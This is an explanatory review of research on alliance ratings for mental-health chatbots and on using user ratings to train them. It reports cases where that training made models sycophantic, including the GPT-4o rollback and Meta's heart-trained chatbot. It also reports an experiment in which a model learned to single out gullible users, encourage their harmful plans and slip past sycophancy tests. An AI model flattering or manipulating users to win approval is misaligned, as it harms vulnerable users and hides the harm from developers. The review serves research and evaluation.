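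A larger trial did relate the two. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed students in Israel to 12 weeks with an AI platform, group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety fell 2.17 points more with the AI than with group therapy, and 2.15 points more than on the waiting list. Group therapy evidently did no better than waiting, so the AI's advantage over it is less impressive. Depression fell 1.99 points more with the AI than on the waiting list, while post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between groups.

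Students who reported a better alliance with the AI improved more, with a standardized coefficient of .58. This figure isn't directly comparable to the pooled correlation of .278 for human therapists because it comes from a structural equation model, which can correct for measurement error and adjust for other variables. If students rated the alliance late in the 12 weeks, reverse causation could account for much of the association, even in a randomized trial. The platform also had a human support team on call, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, so some students may have had people in mind as well as software.

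The timing is clearer in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026), a study of 117 people with cancer who used a relaxation app. The app's coach, Lumy, is a chatbot that follows fixed rules instead of generating its own text. Users rated the alliance at week 4 and their distress at week 10. After adjustment for initial distress, age, sex and expectations, a better alliance was correlated with less distress at .18 (95% CI .00 to .35, with signs reversed so that positive values mean less distress). This is close to the .22 for early ratings in human therapy. But the analysis adjusted for distress at the start, not at week 4, so it doesn't rule out that users rated the alliance higher because their distress had already fallen.

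Lumy's users rated the bond highest, at 4.04 out of 5, and agreement on tasks lowest, at 2.79. But the bond had the weakest correlation with outcome, at .10, which was not statistically significant, compared with .20 for tasks and .19 for goals. Schläpfer and colleagues suggest that the bond's correlation may be weak partly because so many bond scores were near the maximum.

Results for Clare, a chatbot that people can text or call, were weaker still. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) found that alliance ratings correlated at most .20 in either direction with depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety. These correlations come from 53 people, so a favorable correlation of .20 would be compatible with a true value from −.07 to .45. Of the 348 people who actively used Clare, only 21 remained in the eight-week sample.

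Early alliance ratings for Clare averaged 3.76 in the larger baseline study, but only 3.20 among the 53 people who remained at four weeks and 2.91 among the 21 who remained at eight. In human therapy, by contrast, clients who drop out tend to have weaker alliances. Frequent use isn't a reliable sign of a good alliance. Clare users who rated the alliance higher tended to send fewer messages (correlations of −.28 to −.36), whereas *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of chatbot users, found that a better alliance correlated with more frequent use (.26).

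### AI and human feedback in a six-arm trial

The Swedish trial by Hlynsson and colleagues allows a more direct comparison between AI and human helpers. Its 263 participants, all with social anxiety disorder, were divided into six groups. Five groups received nine weeks of internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy, and the sixth was a waitlist. Four of the five treatment groups also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week, two from a language model and two from therapists.

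For each kind of feedback, the researchers told one group the truth about its source and told another group the opposite. This separates the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing that a human or an AI wrote it. Participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them. A psychologist reviewed every AI message before sending it but never changed one. The 13 therapists, most of them students in their final semester, didn't know which clients would think an AI had written the messages they received.

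| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility when people imagined each kind beforehand | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Social anxiety before treatment (0 to 68) | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| Social anxiety after treatment | 28.2 | 24.2 |
| Depression after treatment (PHQ-9) | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Number of negative effects (out of 20) | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The social anxiety scores after treatment cover only 48 of the 88 people in each column. In an analysis that also used the weekly scores of people who left early, the AI groups scored 1.15 points worse (95% CI −3.62 to 5.91). The interval extends above 3.32 points, the limit the researchers had set beforehand, so the trial did not establish that AI feedback was no worse. It stopped early, with 263 of the planned 480 participants.

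Alliance ratings rose during treatment, and neither the true nor the stated source of the feedback had a detectable effect on them. The estimated difference in ratings for people who thought they had an AI helper was small (−0.65, 95% CI −2.86 to 1.57). The deception only partly worked, and many people told that a human wrote their feedback evidently doubted it. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), they averaged 46.5, while people told that it was an AI averaged 26.5.

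Feedback from either source brought no detectable benefit. People who received it finished 0.96 points worse than those who did the program alone, though the interval (−4.69 to 6.60) allows for a modest benefit, and only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave final scores. Treatment as a whole beat waiting by 13.6 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the exercises. The alliance with the feedback writer still grew, so a company that saw its users' alliance ratings rise and their symptoms fall could easily credit its chatbot for improvement that came from the exercises.

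The trial's exploratory analysis, mentioned earlier, found only a small link between alliance and later symptoms. Each extra point on the alliance scale predicted social anxiety 0.11 points lower in the next phase, or .07 in standardized terms. The model also pooled people who received AI feedback with those who received human feedback, so we can't tell from it whether an alliance with an AI predicts improvement as well as one with a therapist.

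### Do alliance questions mean the same thing with software?

Researchers usually adapt the questionnaires by replacing "my therapist" with the name of the chatbot. Schläpfer and colleagues used "the CanRelax app" in the goal and task items and "Lumy" in the bond items. Researchers disagree about whether the answers still measure an alliance.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) found that users' alliance with the chatbot Ash improved over the study, and concludes that an alliance can form and deepen with software as well as with a human. Average ratings support this to some extent. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of reviews, gives an average of 3.36 out of 5 for conversational agents and 3.80 for the bond alone, close to the figures for human therapists. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health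 Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a diary study, found that emotional credibility and users' sense of agency shaped their connection with a chatbot, and both would matter with a human therapist too.

Schäfer and colleagues doubt that Bordin's idea of an alliance applies to a program with no feelings. High ratings may instead reflect expectations, satisfaction or a habit of treating software as a person. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes a trial in which people reported a better alliance with a chatbot than with an e-book, which also shows that people will answer alliance questions about a book.

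The skeptics are probably right about the bond, but less so about tasks and goals. Bond items concern mutual liking and appreciation, and a chatbot that seems to appreciate its user may only have a warm writing style. Agreement on tasks requires much less of the partner, because people can judge whether breathing exercises make sense for their problem regardless of whether a therapist or a program suggests them. Lumy's results fit this distinction, since tasks and goals predicted later distress better than the bond did. But human-supported internet programs show much the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the bond questions mean something different with software.

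The dispute matters most for comparisons between humans and software. If people use the bond items differently for a chatbot, an average of 3.59 for Therabot and a similar average for human therapists may reflect different experiences. The dispute matters less for predicting which users of one chatbot will improve, because a score can help with that even if it is unclear what it measures.

Even then, the total score can mislead. Lumy's average total was 3.43, with the bond at 4.04 and tasks at 2.79. An app with those two scores swapped would have the same total, but its users would be much more convinced by the exercises and less attached to the coach. Lumy's designers made it express empathy and celebrate users' achievements, which probably raised the bond score. Developers who use the total as a training signal could raise it the same way without making the exercises more useful.

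## What training on ratings does to their link with outcomes

Clinics use ratings to learn about past conversations. Developers of AI helpers can also train on them, which changes later conversations. A rating that predicts outcome can still be a poor training target, because training also reinforces replies that raise the rating without helping the user. There is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a model more flattering and that people often rate flattering replies highly. None of the studies below measured users' symptoms, so the effect on their mental health is unknown.

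### How a rating becomes a training signal

A language model can write many different replies to the same message. Training on ratings makes the well-rated ones more likely, usually in three steps:

1. People judge replies. They may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or read two replies to the same message and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgments, because training needs far more scores than people could give.
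3. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the usual formula for the second step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common name for this kind of training.) If the reward model gives two replies the scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y$ is

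$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, but the formula has no term for how the user is doing a month later.

The first two steps only predict ratings, while the third optimizes them. The same difference arises in ordinary therapy. A clinic may notice that clients who call a session helpful tend to recover, and use their ratings to predict recovery. But if a therapist learns to say whatever gets clients to call the session helpful, the correlation may no longer hold for that therapist.

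### Choosing the best of 16 replies

The simplest way to optimize a rating is to have the model write several replies and send only the one with the highest rating. If ratings are normally distributed, the best of 16 replies will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If outcome also rises with the rating in a straight line, the expected gain in outcome is

$$\text{gain} = r\,m_N$$

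where $r$ is the correlation between rating and outcome across replies, and $m_N$ is the average height of the best of $N$ ratings in standard deviations. With $r = .28$, the gain is about 0.49 standard deviations. With $r = .065$, it is about 0.11.

These two therapy correlations are .28 across clients and .065 across one client's sessions. Choosing among 16 replies depends on the correlation across possible answers to the same message from the same person. Neither figure measures that correlation, which could be higher or lower than either.

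The gain is also smaller than it sounds, because the standard deviation here covers only the differences in outcome caused by the choice of reply. If that standard deviation were half a point on a user's final PHQ-9 score, the gain would be a quarter of a point with the higher correlation and about a twentieth of a point with the lower one. Over a hundred replies, such small gains might add up or cancel out.

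An imperfect reward model reduces the gain further. If its scores correlate .5 with users' real ratings and its errors are unrelated to outcome, the expected gains halve to 0.25 and 0.06.

### When the top-rated replies are the wrong ones

The straight-line assumption matters most at the top of the scale, where the selected replies come from. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is pure flattery, which assures users that they did everything right. These replies always get a rating five standard deviations above the average of the others, and leave users half a standard deviation worse off on average. All other replies follow the line with $r = .28$. The expected outcome of sending the best-rated of $N$ replies is then

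$$.99^N \times .28\,m_N \;-\; (1-.99^N)\times 0.5$$

| Replies to choose from | Chance of sending a flattering reply | Expected outcome with no flattery available | Expected outcome with flattery available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.79 | −0.40 |

Selection helps at first, but with 256 replies to choose from, users are worse off than with no selection. The developers would have had little warning from checking the correlation between ratings and outcomes beforehand, because flattery lowers it only from .28 to about .23 across all the replies the model writes before selection.

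Training can have the same effect as selection. Idealized training multiplies the probability of each reply $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the reward is the rating in standard deviations, the share of flattering replies in this example rises from 1% to 10% at $\beta = 0.5$, 48% at $\beta = 1$ and 97% at $\beta = 2$.

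Shapira and colleagues prove the general result for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Under weak training, agreement with users' false beliefs increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong training, the highest-scoring replies have the most influence, so a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even when correcting replies score higher on average. The flattering replies in the table have a similar effect.

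They also tested how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. For those questions, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set led to more agreement with the user's mistake. For the rest it led to less, so optimization would have made the replies to most of these questions more accurate.

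Support conversations may be a harder case, because a reply about a quarrel with a sister can't be checked against a correct answer. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message rates the replies, since that person shares the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but it would apply to support chats in which users rate the replies to their own messages.

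### Two companies that trained on users' reactions

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

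Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained on thumbs ratings could do well on these whether or not it had become more helpful.

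This is a company's early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but not when they never notice the problem, like the men in Massachusetts who still valued their program thirty years later.

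Meta's experiment better isolates the effect of users' reactions. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about 1 message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that the developers had not trained to earn hearts, the predicted changes in how often users gave hearts correlated .95 with the actual changes.

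They then used it as a training signal, alongside separate signals for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

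Optimization can exploit a harmless correlation. Users often give a heart as a friendly way to end a chat, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the original data. After training, the model said goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight sometimes did so at every turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These are the conversations most like therapy, in which asking a follow-up question is often more useful than closing on a cheerful note. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' preferences. Its fall shows that hearts and annotators' judgments, which had generally been correlated, diverged as the weight on hearts increased, but it doesn't show that users were worse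 off.

### Do people prefer replies that make them worse off?

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their actions or did not. Those whose actions it endorsed became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the replies about 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use the AI again.

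Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that disapproved, so part of the difference in ratings may be a dislike of criticism. They measured people's intentions right after the chat, but not whether those people later made peace.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one over a longer period. Their main study had 1,364 participants. Some were in a control group, and the rest talked about personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one, and felt better and more understood afterwards. But they did not feel more understood by other people or become more open to being wrong, and they were slightly less satisfied with their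 social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

The drop in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had labeled that measure exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. The lack of a benefit is more informative, because a developer who trained on the session ratings would have chosen the sycophantic AI. When 500 other people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version, 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

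Other experiments suggest that this preference has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people economic and social decisions to make, some with an AI to consult. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but on average it moved people away from that leaning. It also made them 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a right answer, presumably because its advice was informative as well as agreeable. Users found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

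Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that making a model more sycophantic than normal did not improve its ratings. An "objective" version was rated lower for respect and satisfaction, but when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, it was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the normal version. The ratings had little to do with results in a writing task, where people wrote about equally good emails whichever version they used.

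These results are consistent if people like about as much agreement as today's models already provide. Training on ratings would then make a blunt model more agreeable but wouldn't change an ordinary one much, at least for the average user. The economic decisions were also less personal than a family conflict, where people may want more agreement. This limit is somewhat reassuring for developers, but a model trained on individual conversations can treat some users differently from the average one.

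### Harm to a few users

An older experiment shows how training on ratings could lead a model to single out vulnerable people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In some chats, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence. The simulated users approved when the model encouraged them to act on these temptations, and within a few rounds of training it began to do so.

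The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The model learned to recognize them from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. Further safety training, or using AI judges to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for sycophancy often did not detect the problem.

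The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would do so. It does show that averages can hide harm to a small share of users. If 2% of users ended up one standard deviation worse off and the other 98% improved by 0.05 standard deviations, the average outcome would still rise by about 0.03 standard deviations.

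Data from real users suggest something similar. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions, received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the rest.

Users seem to rate a chat lower when they recognize the harm by the end of it, and may rate it higher when they mistake the harm for help. Approval was still above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different reply, so the above-average approval may partly reflect the kind of people or topics involved.

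### Support models trained on preferences or emotion scores

Developers of emotional support models have also used judgments other than thumbs ratings. An early example is *CheerBots* (Jhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which trained chatbots with a simulated person whose emotional state changed during the conversation. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rewarded replies for showing a similar level of empathy to a reference reply.

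*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) uses synthetic judgments about which of two counseling replies is better. Two professional psychotherapists annotated preferences to check the quality of these judgments. *RLVER* (2025) describes a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after every reply. The final score is the training signal.

| Work | What the training signal rewards | What the developers tested |
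|---|---|---|
| Jhan and colleagues | A simulated person's emotional state | Automatic measures and human ratings of the replies |
| Ma and colleagues | Empathy similar to that of a reference reply | Automatic measures and human ratings of the replies |
| *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* | Replies that fit counseling preferences | Accuracy in predicting which reply is preferred |
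| *RLVER* | A simulated user's final emotion score | The simulated user's final emotion score |

None of these tests followed real clients' symptoms. They show that the models learned what the developers rewarded, which is necessary for a good support model but provides little evidence about recovery. *RLVER* has the narrowest test of the four because it uses the same score to train the model and to measure success. The developers chose fixed rules for the score partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in a learned reward model. That removes one source of error, but the simulated user may still react differently from a real one.

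Even a perfect simulation of a user's mood would be closer to a session rating than to an outcome. Therapy for anxiety often involves facing what one fears, which tends to make people feel worse before they feel better. A model trained on how users feel at the end of a chat could learn to avoid suggesting that they face their fears.

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) describes a system for practical tasks, but its method would be useful for support models. The method generates several replies to the same message and rewards each according to how much better the simulated user feels after it than after the others. The therapy studies lack such a comparison. However, the user is again simulated, and the emotion is measured at the next message.

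### The case for training on ratings

The main advantage of ratings is speed. A user can give a thumbs-up within seconds, while a change in symptoms takes weeks to show and can also reflect other events in that time. Even when a developer has a later symptom score, it is hard to tell which of several hundred replies contributed to it. A rating of a single reply is a weaker measure of benefit, but it shows which reply the user liked.

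Ratings also give users a say in what good support looks like. Otherwise developers or paid annotators decide, and their priorities may differ from those of the people who need the support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users valued its validation as support in difficult times and as a safe place to explore ideas, and some compared it to established therapeutic technique. In about 9% of the discussions, users worried that ChatGPT endorsed harmful thoughts and poor decisions. Both views are reasonable. A therapist may also validate a client's anger without endorsing the angry email the client plans to send, but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user approved of the validation or the endorsement.

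People may also stay with support they like for long enough to benefit. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts in a user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and continued use isn't recovery, but many support apps lose most of their users within weeks. If a program lowers PHQ-9 scores by 3 points for people who finish it and does nothing for those who quit, a warmer style that raised completion from 40% to 50% would raise the average benefit from 1.2 to 1.5 points. The program would still do more good overall if the change reduced its effect on those who finish by less than a fifth.

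This argument supports giving ratings some weight, but not maximizing them. At Meta, the lower weight on hearts produced a third of the increase in hearts that the higher weight did, with a quarter of the loss in helpfulness and without the repeated goodbyes. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented conversations, using it to choose among up to 32 replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

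Low ratings are probably safer to use than high ones. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean something went wrong. Developers can use them to find failed conversations without training the model to seek approval.

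## Testing a rating against later outcomes before relying on it

A team that runs a support chatbot can find out whether its ratings are worth using by checking for two results. Among users of one version, those who give better ratings should have better outcomes later. When the team randomly assigns users to different versions, the version with better ratings should also have better outcomes. Most chatbot studies provide the first result at best, but in medicine, a quick measure can replace a slow one only if both results hold.

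### What medicine requires of a substitute

Drug trials often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), a surrogate is validated when there is strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit. American regulators can then approve a drug because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting to see whether it prevents strokes.

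A correlation between a rating and later outcomes isn't enough to justify relying on the rating. After a heart attack, people with more than ten premature heartbeats an hour are much more likely to die suddenly. Three drugs greatly reduced these extra beats, but when researchers tested them in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials, the drugs markedly increased deaths, presumably because they also affected the heart in other ways.

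A guideline for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, therefore asks for two associations. The individual-level association is the correlation between surrogate and outcome across people. The trial-level association is the correlation between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. For chatbots, suppose comparison $k$ between two versions changes the average rating by $\Delta R_k$ and the average outcome by $\Delta O_k$. Over many comparisons, the team wants to know whether

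$$\Delta O_k = \alpha + \gamma\,\Delta R_k + \varepsilon_k$$

has a clearly positive $\gamma$, an $\alpha$ near zero and small errors $\varepsilon_k$.

In human therapy, clients who rate the alliance higher tend to have better outcomes. The trial-level evidence, on whether interventions that raise alliance ratings also improve outcomes, comes from a few studies of therapist training and supervision and is very uncertain. Validated surrogates are almost always biological measurements, which a treatment can't change by being agreeable. A chatbot can raise a user's rating that way, so the trial-level test matters even more for ratings than for blood pressure.

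### Fixing the outcome and the starting point

The team should choose the outcome measure, the follow-up date and the analysis before it collects any data. If it tests a rating with no predictive value against four outcomes at three dates, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 46% ($1 - .95^{12}$), assuming the tests are independent.

The outcome measure should match the purpose of the service. For example, a service that helps people with low mood could use the PHQ-9. A PHQ-9 score taken less than two weeks after the rating would partly reflect how the user felt before the rating. A gap of six to eight weeks is safer because it also gives short-lived effects time to fade.

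The team should also measure at least one possible harm. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal). People who trusted the chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end. A team that collected only trust ratings would have interpreted high trust as a good result and missed the dependence.

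Users should complete the outcome measure before their first conversation. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, people who started out lonelier tended to end up lonelier, with each extra point of loneliness at the start predicting 0.88 extra points at the end. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could not tell how that week had affected it.

### Collecting the ratings

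The user should give the rating, and the team should ask everyone in the study for it, since people who press a thumbs-up button unprompted may be unusual. The end of the second week is a reasonable time to ask, because some of the novelty has worn off by then but most of the improvement is probably still to come.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) shows that ratings can change with repeated use. The study randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a model, from cold and formal to very warm, for a conversation every weekday over four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. A team that compared only first impressions would have greatly overestimated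 how much users prefer warmth.

The wording of the rating question also matters. Over the whole month, users rated the warm versions 7.4 points higher for being engaging and 5.4 points higher for being likeable, but only 0.2 points higher for being helpful, which was not statistically significant. The warm versions did not improve users' emotional or social health more than the cold versions did. In this trial, a question about helpfulness would have misled developers less than one about likeability. But helpfulness ratings can also mislead, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated a sycophantic AI as more helpful.

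The questionnaire should cover agreement on goals and tasks as well as warmth, and the team should analyze each part separately. If the team wants to use an AI judge later, it should have the judge score the same conversations now and test those scores against outcomes in the same way.

### Following people who stop using the service

Users who leave may have recovered, lost interest or gotten worse, and a questionnaire inside the app will reach none of them. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, 439 of 1,182 people completed a second survey about a year after the first. About a quarter of those who responded (108 people) no longer used chatbots, so a survey that reached only current users would have missed them.

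Some studies deliberately exclude people who have no follow-up data. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, required at least one follow-up assessment from each of the 299 users of the chatbot Ash they followed. Only 35% of them used Ash at any time in the second half of the year. Schläpfer and colleagues, who studied the relaxation coach Lumy, lacked the necessary follow-up data for 160 of 277 people. Those 160 were similar to the others at intake, but their later outcomes may still have differed.

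Users who do not return the questionnaire can change the result a great deal. Suppose 400 of 1,000 users return it and they improved by an average of 5 points. The average for all 1,000 is 5 if the other 600 improved equally, but 2 if they did not change.

Statistical corrections can help when some people don't return for the follow-up. *Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction, which models both who returns and how they feel, and adjusts for any connection between the two. But these corrections depend on assumptions about the people who are missing. It's better to get more answers by collecting an email address or phone number at the start, keeping the follow-up short and paying participants to complete it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, kept about 95% of their paid participants for two to three weeks.

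### Estimating the association

For each version of the chatbot, the team can then fit

$$O_i = b_0 + b_1 R_i + b_2 S_{0i} + b_3 S_{1i} + e_i$$

where $O_i$ is user $i$'s symptom score at follow-up, $R_i$ is the rating, $S_{0i}$ is the symptom score at intake and $S_{1i}$ is the score just before the rating. The coefficient $b_1$ is negative if users who gave higher ratings ended up with fewer symptoms than their earlier scores predicted. Including $S_{1i}$ guards against reverse causation.

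Hull and colleagues found that alliance ratings at week 2 accounted for 9% of the variance in depression and 11% of the variance in anxiety at week 6, equivalent to correlations of about .30 and .33. These correlations are strong for early ratings. Users also reported their symptoms at week 2, which a team needs to know to adjust for earlier change.

The number of people required to detect a correlation of $r$ is roughly

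$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning a four in five chance of detecting a real correlation of the size the study is designed to find. Detecting a correlation of .28 takes about 98 people, and detecting one of .10 takes about 783. Schläpfer and colleagues found a correlation of .18 among 117 people, but detecting one of that size with 80% power would take about 240. These figures count only people with complete data, so if half of users return the last questionnaire, the team would need to recruit twice as many.

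### Randomizing users between versions

The final step is to randomly assign new users to versions that differ in their ratings and compare the outcomes of everyone assigned, including those who quit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of the well-being app Flourish, included all participants in its comparison regardless of how much they used the app.

Comparing two versions of a treatment can't test an alliance rating if both versions score the same. *Anna vs. Judith* describes a trial that randomized people with social anxiety to an AI that delivered psychodynamic therapy or one that delivered cognitive behavioral therapy. Alliance ratings followed the same course in both groups, so comparing the groups' symptoms can't show whether a version with a better alliance works better.

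To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations with 80% power, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{d^2}$$

people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between intake and final scores if the analysis adjusts for intake, and zero if it doesn't.

| Difference in outcome between versions | People per version, no adjustment | People per version, adjusted for intake ($\rho = .7$) |
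|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 89 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 201 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 801 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 3,203 |

The difference in outcomes between two versions of the same chatbot would probably be even smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose a new version raises ratings by 0.3 standard deviations. If the pooled correlation of .28 from human therapy were entirely causal and applied to chatbots, outcomes would improve by .28 × 0.3, or 0.084 standard deviations. Detecting that improvement would require about 2,200 people per version, or 1,100 after adjusting for intake scores. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomized 185 people to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment only. With about 62 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation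 or more.

Luettgau and colleagues' trial produced a null result that is hard to interpret. Its 2,302 participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. In both groups, people who later followed the AI's advice reported better well-being than those who didn't. In the personal-problem group, the difference was 0.11 units on the researchers' scale. That group was also more likely to follow the advice (76% versus 60%), but its well-being after two to three weeks was no better than the hobby group's.

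This trial couldn't have detected the benefit expected from its proxy, so it only looks like the heart drugs, where the proxy rose and the outcome didn't. If following advice helped by 0.11, an extra 16% of people following it would raise the group average by less than 0.02, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from −0.07 to 0.04. Kirk and colleagues' null result is more informative because it rules out an advantage of more than 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health for the warm versions. However, their participants came from the general population, and people in distress might respond differently.

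A comparison group without the chatbot also helps separate the chatbot's effect from other changes over time. Fang and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly during their trial, but because everyone used a chatbot, they note that the holidays or the season could explain the drop. In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but more steeply among students with the app, so attributing the whole decline to the app would have overstated its effect.

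One comparison gives only one value each of $\Delta R_k$ and $\Delta O_k$, so the team should repeat the trial with later versions and record whether larger gains in ratings come with larger gains in outcomes. It should also repeat the trial after training on the rating, because optimization can favor replies that were too rare to affect the first test. A team with a few hundred users probably can't validate a rating this way, and should judge major changes by their effect on symptoms.

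### Signs that the rating is failing

Some warning signs appear before a full trial is finished:

- **Ratings rise while symptoms stay flat.** In Hull and colleagues' pilot, the alliance with Ash averaged 3.96 at week 6, above the 3.45 that Schäfer and colleagues treat as high. But 57% of users fell into a group whose symptoms and social functioning did not clearly respond.
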